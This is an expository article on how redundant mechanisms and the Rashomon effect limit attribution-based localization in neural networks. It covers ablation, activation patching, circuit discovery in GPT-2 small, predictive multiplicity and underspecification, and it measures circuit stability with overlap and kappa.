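# How the existence of many equally good explanations limits safety interventions based on attribution

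## Locating a behaviour inside a model in order to change it

In neural network research, localization means identifying the parts of a model that are responsible for a behaviour or a piece of knowledge. These parts may be weights (the numbers adjusted during training), neurons, attention heads, whole layers or the connections between them. Localization is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. Safety researchers want to find the responsible parts so that they can change them. If a small set of weights holds a piece of dangerous knowledge, for example, it may be possible to remove that knowledge without changing the rest of the model. However, quite different sets of parts can pass the same tests of responsibility, and most methods return only one set.

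### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. At each token's position the model carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. Each layer changes it in two steps. The attention heads, which work side by side, bring in information from earlier positions in the text. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) then transforms the numbers at each position separately; its individual units are the neurons. All these components take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it, so that for one layer:

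new stream = old stream + sum of the attention heads' outputs + the MLP layer's output

Because the outputs are added together, a head in layer 2 can affect a head in layer 9 directly, whatever the layers between them do. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output can enter another. GPT-2 small, a standard test model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has about 32,000 edges on the usual count. An explanation in terms of edges is a subset of them, and there are about 2^32,000 subsets.

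### Testing what a part contributes

An attribution method scores each input or internal part of a model by its estimated contribution to an output. The scores that take the least computation come from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a part's activation (its value on a given input) changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every part. But gradients describe only the effects of very small changes, so researchers who want firmer evidence usually intervene by changing the activation outright and running the model again.

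Ablation removes a part's contribution, and there are three common ways to do it. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to zero. This is simple, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the part's average output as a constant. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found the results noisy in practice. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of prompts, which removes only what varies across those prompts. The average can still be a value that never occurs in the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose mean is the empty centre. Resampling ablation uses the activation from a different input, which is more realistic but requires a suitable second prompt. The choice matters because each kind of ablation can lead to a different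 answer for the same model and task.

Activation patching copies activations from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with two prompts about landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every other component. Because the two prompts share their language and grammar, the test picks out only components that respond to the difference between them, and misses those that register, for example, that the sentence is in English.

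Patching can be done in two directions. In denoising, the researcher starts from a corrupted prompt, on which the model fails to give the answer, and restores one activation from the clean prompt. If the model then gives the answer, that activation was sufficient to restore it. In noising, the researcher starts from the clean prompt and inserts a corrupted activation. If the model no longer gives the answer, the original activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

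### Circuits and the uses of a location

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher proposes as carrying out a given task. The main test is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task when everything else is ablated. A standalone circuit, which some papers call a sheaf, meets a stricter test by performing the task with everything outside it set to zero. Researchers built the early circuits by hand, over many rounds of patching. The algorithm ACDC, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), automates those experiments. It works backwards from the output, removing one connection at a time, and permanently discards a connection if removing it changes the output by less than a chosen threshold.

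Attempts to use a location mostly follow one template, which *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) sets out in four steps. A researcher uses a heuristic to pick a candidate location, collects the model's activations there on a set of inputs, edits them and generates new outputs. If the behaviour changes as expected, the researcher counts the change as evidence that the location was right.

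In model editing, an engineer changes the located part so that the model states a different fact or behaves differently. In localized unlearning, the engineer updates only the weights thought to store some private or dangerous knowledge, hoping to erase it without other damage. In an audit, an auditor uses the located circuit as evidence of how the system reaches its outputs, and therefore of whether to trust it, without having to change the model permanently.

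All three uses rely on the assumption that one place in the model is responsible for the behaviour, though papers seldom state it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, call this the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, which holds that each function of a network has a unique, or nearly unique, internal mechanism. They find the assumption in how researchers score their methods. Some benchmarks give higher scores for matching a single circuit that the designers fixed in advance. Others favour the smallest circuit that keeps performance high, which presumes that ever smaller circuits converge on one essential core. Bayat Makou and colleagues also point to the common habit of writing about "the" circuit for a task. If the assumption is false, an engineer can delete a correctly located mechanism and still find the behaviour there.

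### Two parts that each suffice

A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose an output y depends on two parts, a and b, by the rule y = min(1, a + b), and that a = b = 1 on the prompt of interest. The two parts could represent attention heads that supply the same answer to a later component whose response has a ceiling of 1. Their sum is 2, which the ceiling reduces to 1.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a network of this form to show that single perturbations and gradients both fail when an output has saturated. The table below gives the results of the standard tests. The row on mean ablation uses the additional assumption that a and b are both 1 on half of the prompts and both 0 on the rest, so each has a mean of 0.5.

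| Test | Arithmetic | Parts returned |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablate one part | min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, no change | neither |
| Take the gradient at a = b = 1 | min(1, 1.01 + 1) = 1, slope 0 | neither |
| Zero-ablate both parts | min(1, 0 + 0) = 0 | the pair |
| Mean-ablate both parts | min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1, no change | neither |
| Start from a = b = 0, restore one part | min(1, 1 + 0) = 1 | a and b, each alone |
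| Greedy search, a before b | without a: 1; then without b: 0 | b |
| Greedy search, b before a | without b: 1; then without a: 0 | a |

Every line of arithmetic is correct, but the answers range from "neither" to "both". Part a is sufficient, because restoring it alone brings back the whole output, but it is not necessary, because the output remains when only a is removed. The same is true of b. The output needs at least one of the two, and a score for a single part cannot express that requirement.

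The greedy rows matter most for what follows because ACDC searches greedily. If it tests a first, it discards a because the output doesn't change. The output then depends on b alone, so b looks indispensable. If it tests b first, a looks indispensable instead. Both one-part circuits are perfectly faithful, but they share no parts, and only the testing order determines which one ACDC returns. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this on a one-layer toy transformer with two heads and the same rule, written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. In the noising direction, ACDC returned one head, depending on the search order. A method that learns which edges to keep also returned one, depending on its starting values, and a gradient method returned neither. All three methods returned both heads in the denoising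 direction.

Denoising does not always work, however. If the output had required both a and b (an AND instead of an OR), restoring either one alone would have had no effect, but noising would have found both.

Integrated gradients, a more careful attribution method that Shrikumar and colleagues discuss as a remedy for saturation, does not settle the matter either. It averages the gradient while the inputs grow from zero to their actual values. In the example, the slope for each part is 1 until the sum reaches the ceiling, halfway along, and 0 afterwards, so each part scores one half. This is a sensible division of credit, but the rule y = (a + b)/2 gives the same scores, even though removing either part halves the output under that rule and leaves it unchanged in the example. Someone who wants to switch the output off needs to know which rule holds, and cannot tell from the scores.

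According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a patching result supports the claim that a set of components is sufficient to shift the output, but not the usual interpretation that the set is *the* mechanism, which would also require showing that it is necessary and unique. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives a formula for how patching and ablation differ in a simplified model. The effect of patching depends on how much a component's activation differs between the two prompts, whereas the effect of ablation depends on how much activation is present on a single prompt. Without further assumptions, neither quantity bounds the other. A researcher who runs only one of the two tests will therefore see redundancy as an anomaly, either a component that looks dispensable under ablation or a recovery that overshoots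 under patching.

It is unclear how often real models behave like the example. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) compares the example's structure to two rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it, and notes that nobody had yet shown a clean case in a large language model. The effects of parallel parts more often add up, so that removing or restoring any one part has a measurable effect. In that case the exact zeros in the table are an idealization, but the tests can still disagree. If the ceiling is raised to 1.5, removing one part lowers the output by 0.5, while restoring one when both are missing raises it by 1, twice as much.

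Mueller does count a related pattern, preemption, as established. In preemption, one rock breaks the bottle, and the other would have broken it if the first had not. In a network, a second component takes over when the first fails. Ablating only the second component has no visible effect, so a researcher has to remove the first to detect the second's role. The best-known example comes from the most widely used task in circuit research.

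### Indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues introduced the task in 2022. The model reads an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and should continue it with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts. Across all of them, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

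The task suits circuit work because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues traced that procedure to 26 attention heads in seven classes. "Duplicate token heads" detect that John has already appeared, "S-inhibition heads" steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover heads" copy the remaining name to the output. Mean-ablating every head outside the circuit preserved 87% of the gap between the logits. The MLP layers stayed in place throughout, and the model cannot do the task without those after the first, so the circuit explains only the attention heads' part of the computation.

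Wang and colleagues then removed all the name mover heads at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the gap shrank by only 5%. Other heads that had done little name copying before had begun to copy the name, and they added eight of these "backup name mover heads" to the circuit. Compensation can be less complete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a later study in which backup components restored about 70% of the lost effect. In that case, removing the original component still has a visible effect, but the component looks less important than it is.

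The discovery led Wang and colleagues to add a second test besides faithfulness. They started from a version of the two-part example in which two identical circuits are joined by an OR. Either circuit is faithful on its own, but an explanation should include both. They call a circuit complete if it and the full model still behave alike after any set of the circuit's parts is removed from both. There are too many sets to test them all. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small discrepancies, but a greedy search for bad cases found sets that produced a discrepancy of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. So even this unusually thorough circuit left out much of what the model can fall back on. The faithfulness test did not reveal this problem, since a smaller circuit without the backup heads scored about as well on it.

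*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives three practical reasons why researchers still use the task on GPT-2 small: the answer is a single token, the prompts vary along controlled dimensions, and there is an existing literature to compare with. The task is narrow and the model is very small by present standards, but this is where claims to have found the responsible parts have had the most scrutiny. It is therefore a fair place to ask whether a localization method that returns a set of heads, weights or edges has found the mechanism behind the behaviour, or just an arbitrary one of the many sets that would have passed the same tests.

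## Many models that fit the same data equally well

Statisticians faced a version of this problem with whole models well before anyone searched a language model for circuits. Several models can predict a dataset equally well but explain it differently, so an analyst has to decide which explanation to believe. Leo Breiman raised this problem in 2001 and named it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) recounts how Breiman trained a neural network 100 times on three-dimensional data, each time from different random starting weights, and "found 32 distinct minima, each of which gave a different picture". All had about the same error on test data.

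Breiman meant this as a warning. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) interprets it to mean that analysts should not use one model's explanation to draw conclusions about the process behind the data, at least until they have ruled out competing models. Later researchers turned the warning into definitions and measurements. Only some of their results apply to the parts of a single trained network, so it matters what each definition counts.

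### The Rashomon set

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave the formal version. An analyst chooses a class of models F (all linear models on certain inputs, say), a loss L that measures prediction error, a reference model and a margin ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference:

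R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε }

Definitions of a Rashomon set vary in the details. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024) uses a relative margin, which admits any model whose loss is at most (1 + ε) times the reference model's. With a reference loss of 0.20 and ε = 0.05, this rule admits losses up to 0.21, while an absolute margin of ε admits losses up to 0.25. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviewed 80 papers on the subject and proposed a broader rule, under which two models belong to the same set if they are close enough on every performance metric the developer has chosen, which may include metrics other than loss.

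Fisher and colleagues wanted to know how much good models depend on a particular input variable. They first defined the model reliance of a single model. The analyst replaces the variable's value in each case with a value from an unrelated case, so that it no longer carries any information about the outcome, and measures how much the loss grows:

model reliance = loss with the variable scrambled / ordinary loss

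A model reliance of 1 means that the model does not rely on the variable, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the variable doubles the loss. Scrambling a variable is much like resampling ablation, but applied to an input instead of an internal part of the model. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the Rashomon set. A narrow range means that every good model relies on the variable to about the same degree, while a wide range means that the data do not determine how important the variable is.

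An interval for one feature doesn't show how features trade off. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) therefore records how much each good model relies on every feature, so an analyst can see whether models that rely less on one feature rely more on another. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) warns that importance measures computed over a Rashomon set can also be unstable when the dataset changes slightly.

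The interval is also hard to compute for neural networks. Fisher and colleagues can bound it for linear models and some flexible extensions of them, but they call this an open problem for model classes in which even finding the single best model is unsolved. Researchers usually train many networks and keep the good ones. As Li and colleagues point out, such a sample is only a subset of the true Rashomon set, so its range can be too narrow but never too wide.

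### Counting conflicting predictions

Two models can make the same number of errors on different cases. Marx and colleagues call the result predictive multiplicity, meaning that models which perform almost equally well overall give conflicting predictions for individual cases. They measure it relative to a baseline model, the one that a developer would normally deploy, and use two numbers:

- Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one model in the Rashomon set gives a different prediction from the baseline.
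- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced the baseline with one other model from the set.

Ambiguity is always at least as large as discrepancy, because the changes it counts can come from different competing models, while the changes counted in discrepancy must all come from a single one.

Marx and colleagues illustrate both with 100 data points that have two yes-or-no features, 25 points for each combination. The correct label is positive when exactly one feature is 1. No linear classifier can get all four combinations right, and four different ones get three right:

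| Features (x1, x2) | Correct label | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | + |
| (0, 1) | + | + | + | − | + |
| (1, 0) | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 1) | − | + | − | − | − |

Each classifier makes 25 errors, and any two differ on 50 points, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, because every point gets each label from at least one classifier.

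When two yes-or-no classifiers differ on a case, exactly one of them is wrong, so the number of cases on which they differ cannot exceed their combined number of errors. Discrepancy is therefore at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. The example reaches this limit, which is 2 × 25% + 0 = 50%. A very accurate baseline leaves little room for conflicting predictions on the data used to test it.

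Real datasets often allow many models of similar accuracy. Marx and colleagues studied eight datasets on criminal recidivism, including one of 5,380 cases from a well-known investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. The best linear classifier for rearrest was wrong on 32.7% of its training cases. Among linear classifiers at most one percentage point worse, a single one could disagree with the best on 17% of cases (discrepancy), and 44% of cases received a different prediction from at least one of them (ambiguity). Adding a second criterion, the smallest accuracy gap between racial groups, did not produce a unique choice, because 102 models came within 1% of the best on that criterion too.

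Those figures come from an exact search of the whole Rashomon set. Marx and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation and that many analysts would use, fitting 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties and comparing the good ones. This gave a discrepancy of 7% and an ambiguity of only 10%. A sample of models can show that predictive multiplicity exists, but it can also miss much of it.

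Discrepancy and ambiguity do not always rise together. Among the datasets compared in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), a COMPAS dataset had the highest discrepancy and an apnea dataset had the highest ambiguity. Both measures also changed considerably with the performance metric used to define the set of equally good models.

Hsu and Calmon object to both measures on the ground that they look only at the final label. Suppose that one model gives a case a 49% probability of being positive and another gives it 51%. The labels conflict, although the models are almost identical. Their alternative, Rashomon Capacity, compares the probabilities directly, one case at a time:

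capacity = 2^C, where C = max over weightings of the models of ( min over q of the weighted average of KL(h(x) ‖ q) )

Here h(x) is the list of class probabilities that a model gives for case x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one probability distribution is from another. The inner step finds the distribution q that is closest on average to the models' outputs. The outer step weights the models to make that average distance as large as possible. The capacity works as an effective number of different answers. It is 1 if all the models give the same probabilities, and it equals the number of classes if, for each class, some model is certain of it. It is about 1.0002 for the two models at 49% and 51%, about 1.44 for two models at 10% and 90%, and 2 for two models that are certain of opposite labels.

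### A feature and its copy

Ambiguity, discrepancy and Rashomon Capacity all compare models' outputs, but two models can give identical outputs on all the available data and still use that data very differently.

Suppose that an outcome y equals a feature x1 plus random noise, that x1 and the noise both have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the dataset contains a second feature x2 which always equals x1. Consider the models

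f_w = w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2

for any w between 0 and 1. Since x2 = x1, every one of them outputs exactly x1. They all have the same loss, and there is no case on which any two of them differ. But the gradient with respect to x1 is w, so the attribution to x1 can be anything from none of the output to all of it. For two such models with weights w and v, the difference in output is

f_w − f_v = (w − v)·(x1 − x2)

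which is zero for as long as the features coincide. Once they separate, the models do too. The last column of the table assumes that x2 becomes an unrelated variable with the same mean and variance while y goes on following x1.

| w | Loss while x2 = x1 | Gradient for x1 | Model reliance on x1 | Output at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 | Loss once x2 is unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
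| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Scrambling x1 adds w times the difference between two unrelated values of x1 to the error, which raises the loss from 1 to 1 + 2w². Model class reliance for x1 is therefore the interval from 1 to 3. Scrambling distinguishes the models only because it creates inputs on which x1 and x2 differ, and the dataset contains no such inputs.

Only one value for the sum of the two weights fits the data, so statisticians call the sum identifiable. The split between the weights is not identifiable, and collecting more data of the same kind does not make it so. Under ordinary gradient descent, the starting weights determine the split. Because the two features are equal, both weights receive the same adjustment at every step, and the difference between them never changes. If they start at 0.3 and 0.1, they end at 0.6 and 0.4. An analyst who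 reports that x1 matters more than x2 has described that model correctly, but x1 has the larger weight only because of the random seed.

The example also shows why good accuracy is weaker evidence that explanations will agree than that predictions will. Marx and colleagues' bound on conflicting predictions depends on the baseline's errors. If the noise disappeared and the models became perfect, that bound would fall to zero, but the attribution to x1 would still range from none to all.

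### What training leaves open

Exact copies are rare in practice, but near-copies are common, especially in genetics. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure from genetic variants, using data from a mostly British population. Many variants are so closely correlated that geneticists group them into clusters and keep one representative of each. The models used different representatives. They performed about equally well on further British data, but their performance varied much more on people outside that group. Performance on the British data was only weakly correlated with performance elsewhere (a rank correlation of 0.135).

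D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform similarly well on held-out data. This differs from the more familiar problem of a misleading feature that improves the test score. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in that dataset, so any model trained for accuracy would learn to use them, and two training runs should fail in the same way. In an underspecified problem, some of the equally accurate models avoid the failure, but the procedure cannot select them because their test scores are similar. The evidence for underspecification is therefore a wide spread of results among retrained models, not just a low average.

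In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times with different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each version 20 times, again changing only the seed, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test. The researchers next used sentences in which the pronoun could refer to someone named by profession and the wording made clear whether it did. For each profession, they measured how much the pronoun's gender changed each model's answer and compared this with the percentage of workers in that profession who are women.

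If a model ignored the stereotype, the correlation would be about zero. Across the 100 models it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among models of different types, so changing the seed produced about as much variation as changing the type of model. Test accuracy barely predicted how much a model relied on gender (a rank correlation of 0.08, with a 95% interval that included zero). Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, which suggests that pretraining partly determined how much a model relied on gender.

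Larger models and more pretraining data do not obviously solve the problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points on ordinary images, but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. Copies of a larger classifier, pretrained on a much bigger image collection, varied less on pixelated images (0.8 points) but more on low-contrast images (1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50).

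### Attribution disagreement among equally accurate models

These experiments measure how models behave on unusual inputs, so we can only infer that the models use different information. Other researchers have compared the models' attributions directly.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) made the most recent measurement in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained 8,000 networks, in 80 pools of 100, on five datasets: spoken letters, handwritten digits, simulated waveforms, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. The networks in a pool differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training examples, only in the pattern of dropout (the random switching-off of units during training), or in all three. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a margin of the best in the pool, trying margins from 0.1 to 3 percentage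 points. For pairs of these networks that predicted the same class for the same input, they ran four attribution methods on each network and recorded the fraction of the highest-scoring features that the two shared.

Varying the starting weights generally lowered this fraction more than varying the order of the data or the dropout. The effect was clear on the first three datasets, which are tables of numerical features, and weaker on the two image datasets. On handwritten digits, networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average accuracy of about 95.5%, with a standard deviation of about half a point, so the disagreement would be hard to detect from accuracy. It is unclear why the effect was weaker on images, since the image networks also had a different architecture. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance agreement may be more likely when the top 10% consists of 307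 pixel values instead of a handful of features. That seems doubtful, because two random selections of a tenth of the features share a tenth of their members on average, however many features there are.

Apicella and colleagues also measured how much the networks' predictions conflicted. Ambiguity reached roughly 50% on the colour photographs, where average accuracy was about 86%, and mostly stayed below 20% on the clothing pictures. On the tabular datasets, the pools with different starting weights often had the fewest networks close to the best but the most conflicting predictions among them, so the number of good models is a poor guide to how much their predictions differ.

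In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a collection of news articles, varying only the starting weights within each dataset. They kept the networks within five percentage points of the best. The remaining networks produced nearly identical outputs, with an average distance between two networks' probabilities of 0.002 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the dataset. But the distances between their attributions for the same input and method varied widely in most cases.

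In a comparison like this, noise in the attribution method can look like a difference between models. Several methods estimate their scores by random sampling, and Müller and colleagues found that some networks needed up to twelve times as many samples or calculation steps as others before the scores settled. They used settings high enough for the scores to settle before comparing networks. Even then, different methods gave different scores for the same network. Attribution disagreement is evidence, but not proof, that two networks use different features, and it is even weaker evidence about their internal mechanisms.

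Some of the disagreement may come from having too little data. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) compared near-optimal models on five public datasets using SHAP, a method that divides credit for a prediction among the input features. The explanations varied greatly when the models had fewer than 128 training examples, and gradually converged as the number grew. A larger sample can separate ordinary correlated features, but not features that always occur together. Poiret and colleagues leave neural networks for later work.

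### Models, explanations and interventions

The question so far has been about many models that fit one dataset. An engineer who locates a behaviour to change it has a single trained model, and faces two further questions that are easy to confuse with this one.

| Question | What stays fixed | What varies | What all the candidates achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do many models fit the data? | The dataset | The trained model | Nearly the same loss or accuracy |
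| Do many explanations fit one model? | The trained model | The circuit or other explanation | Nearly the same faithfulness |
| Do many interventions produce one change? | The trained model and the desired change | The place and form of the edit | Nearly the same behaviour afterwards |

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. The term "explanation multiplicity" is most useful when it means that incompatible explanations of one fixed model pass the same tests, but Ganesh and colleagues use it for conflicting explanations of different models.

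A yes to one of the questions does not imply a yes to another. In the copied-feature example, many models fit the data, but each has a clear explanation. The weights show that x1 supplies 60% of the output in the model with w = 0.6 and 20% in the model with w = 0.2. The earlier rule y = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1, is the reverse case. Even if training could produce no other network, part a alone and part b alone would each reproduce the output. A single model with a clear explanation can also allow several interventions that have the same effect. In the model with w = 0.5, when both features are 1, setting x1 to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, and so does setting x2 to zero or halving both.

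The reasoning about selection does carry over from models to explanations. If every candidate passes a test, passing it is no reason to prefer one of them, whether the test is held-out accuracy or faithfulness. In both cases, the number of candidates that pass depends on the metric and the margin, so a claim of uniqueness means little unless the researcher states them. On the COMPAS data, a search limited to models that one fitting method could produce reported an ambiguity of 10%, when the true figure was 44%. A researcher who runs a single circuit-finding algorithm with several settings limits the search in much the same way. Researchers have been able to enumerate the alternatives only in small networks.

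Differences in attributions between retrained networks are no evidence that any one of them contains rival circuits. The two problems also have different causes. Many models fit the same data because the data lack some piece of evidence, such as a case in which x1 and x2 differ. A researcher with a trained model can often supply that evidence by running the model on such an input and reading off w. But in the min(1, a + b) example, a researcher can test every combination of a and b, know the function completely, and still find two parts that each suffice. The model really is redundant, so it is a mistake to ask which one part is responsible.

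### What changes when the model does

An auditor who has the deployed model's weights does not have to choose among the many models that fit the data equally well. Another training run might have produced a network that relies less on gender, but that does not change how much the deployed network relies on it. D'Amour and colleagues similarly conclude from their own tests that an individual result describes one trained model, not its architecture or training method.

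The problem comes back if the auditor cannot examine the model. COMPAS is proprietary, so Fisher and colleagues fitted a broad class of models to its published scores and calculated the range of the models' reliance on race, sex and possible proxies for them. They concluded that these variables were probably not the main factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the well-performing substitute models relies on those variables to the same degree as COMPAS, which nobody outside the company could check.

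The problem also returns when the developer retrains the model. Müller and colleagues warn against using one model's explanation for another, even if the two perform similarly, and storing explanations to save computation works only while the model stays the same. Fine-tuning raises the same concern. D'Amour and colleagues obtained different degrees of stereotyping from a single pretrained BERT by changing only the fine-tuning seed, so an audit of a base model does not automatically cover the versions that customers make from it.

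It is even riskier to assume that a mechanism found in one network will be in the same place in another. Swapping two attention heads in the same transformer layer, along with all their weights, does not change the function the model computes, so a mechanism that reappears after retraining may be in a different head. If the second network uses a different mechanism, the old location is of no use to the engineer.

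It is hard to say how much this matters for the largest language models. In the experiments above, researchers trained the same network between five and 100 times, which is why they used small networks. Training a frontier model even twice would be extremely expensive. Repeated fine-tuning is much cheaper and would at least show how much a finding varies among models fine-tuned from the same base model. Without such a comparison, a localization in one trained model supports conclusions only about that model, and engineers have to repeat it for the next version.

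## Repeating a localization and measuring how far the answer moves

Engineers can repeat a localization on the same model by running the same method with other prompts, another random seed or slightly different settings, then comparing the results. This is the easiest check available because it needs no new training or method, but the results can be hard to interpret. A different circuit may mean that the method is noisy, that the model processes the new prompts differently, or that several circuits do the job equally well and each run returns one of them. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities by comparing only the circuits' parts, so they also compare what the circuits do.

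### Overlap and its chance level

The usual measure of structural similarity is overlap, also known as Jaccard similarity:

overlap = parts in both circuits / parts in at least one of them

The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It runs from 0 for circuits that share no connections to 1 for identical circuits. Two circuits of 1,000 connections each that share 500 have an overlap of 500/1,500, or 0.33, even though each contains half of the other's connections.

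Random circuits also overlap a little. Suppose that two circuits each consist of k connections drawn at random from the E connections in a model. Each connection in the first has a k/E chance of being in the second, so they share about k²/E connections. Together they contain about 2k − k²/E, and dividing the first number by the second gives

chance overlap ≈ k / (2E − k)

Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) uses a count of 32,491 connections for GPT-2 small. If overlap is the number of shared connections divided by the number in either circuit, two random circuits of 1,000 connections have an expected overlap of 1,000/63,982, or 1.6%. Beating this level means little, because two circuits of that size could overlap by 16%, ten times the chance level, and more than 70% of each would still be missing from the other.

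Dividing overlap by its chance level can also rank results misleadingly. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares circuits across seeds on several tasks. The median overlap was 0.53 on indirect object identification and 0.76 on a task about Python documentation, but the first was 205 times the chance level and the second only 45 times. The chance level falls as circuits get smaller relative to the model, so the multiple partly measures size. Differences in size also limit overlap. A circuit that lies inside another one twice as large has an overlap of only 0.5 with it, so *Circuit Condensation* adds a measure of containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies in the larger. Containment was 0.93 on indirect object identification, so those circuits were nearly nested.

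### Agreement and transfer

To compare what two circuits do, a researcher can run both on the same prompts and count how often they are both right or both wrong. This number also needs a chance level. If two circuits are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of prompts and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

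κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, an observed agreement of 68% gives a kappa of 0, and 84% gives 0.5. Full agreement gives 1, and agreement below the chance level gives a negative value. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used kappa to compare the errors of image classifiers and people without counting the agreement that high accuracy alone produces. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared 20 models with people on questions about images. The best models reached a kappa of about 0.4 with the human consensus, while in one condition individual people reached 0.63 with the other participants.

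Correcting for chance agreement can change the interpretation completely. Mahale compared the circuits that different analytic settings produced for indirect object identification. The circuits agreed on about 60% of cases, but their kappa was only 0.015, which means they agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

A transfer test takes a circuit found on one kind of input and runs it on another. The fair comparison is with the circuit found on the second kind of input, because the second kind may simply be harder:

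shortfall = faithfulness of B's circuit on B − faithfulness of A's circuit on B

If two circuits overlap little but each work well on the other's inputs, their structural differences may not matter for the task. If the first circuit does much worse on the second kind of input, that suggests the model handles the two kinds differently, or at least that the circuit lacks something the second kind requires.

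### Resampling the prompts and changing the settings

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, and therefore subject to sampling error. They studied edge attribution patching (EAP) and three variants. EAP estimates the effect of patching each connection by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the activations on two prompts. The popular variant EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the prompts.

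Patching every connection in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, without any approximation, showed that the effects themselves vary from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. EAP's estimates varied even more, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean.

They then tested the stability of whole circuits by repeating the procedure on three kinds of changed data. For the bootstrap test, they drew 100 datasets from the original with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. For the other two tests, they generated new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased the prompts. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56 under the bootstrap, 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrases.

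The table shows the results for the first two tests. The tasks were indirect object identification, completing a date with a later year, and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Task | Model | Overlap, bootstrap | Circuit error, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Circuit error, new datasets |
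|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% | 0.88 | 3% |
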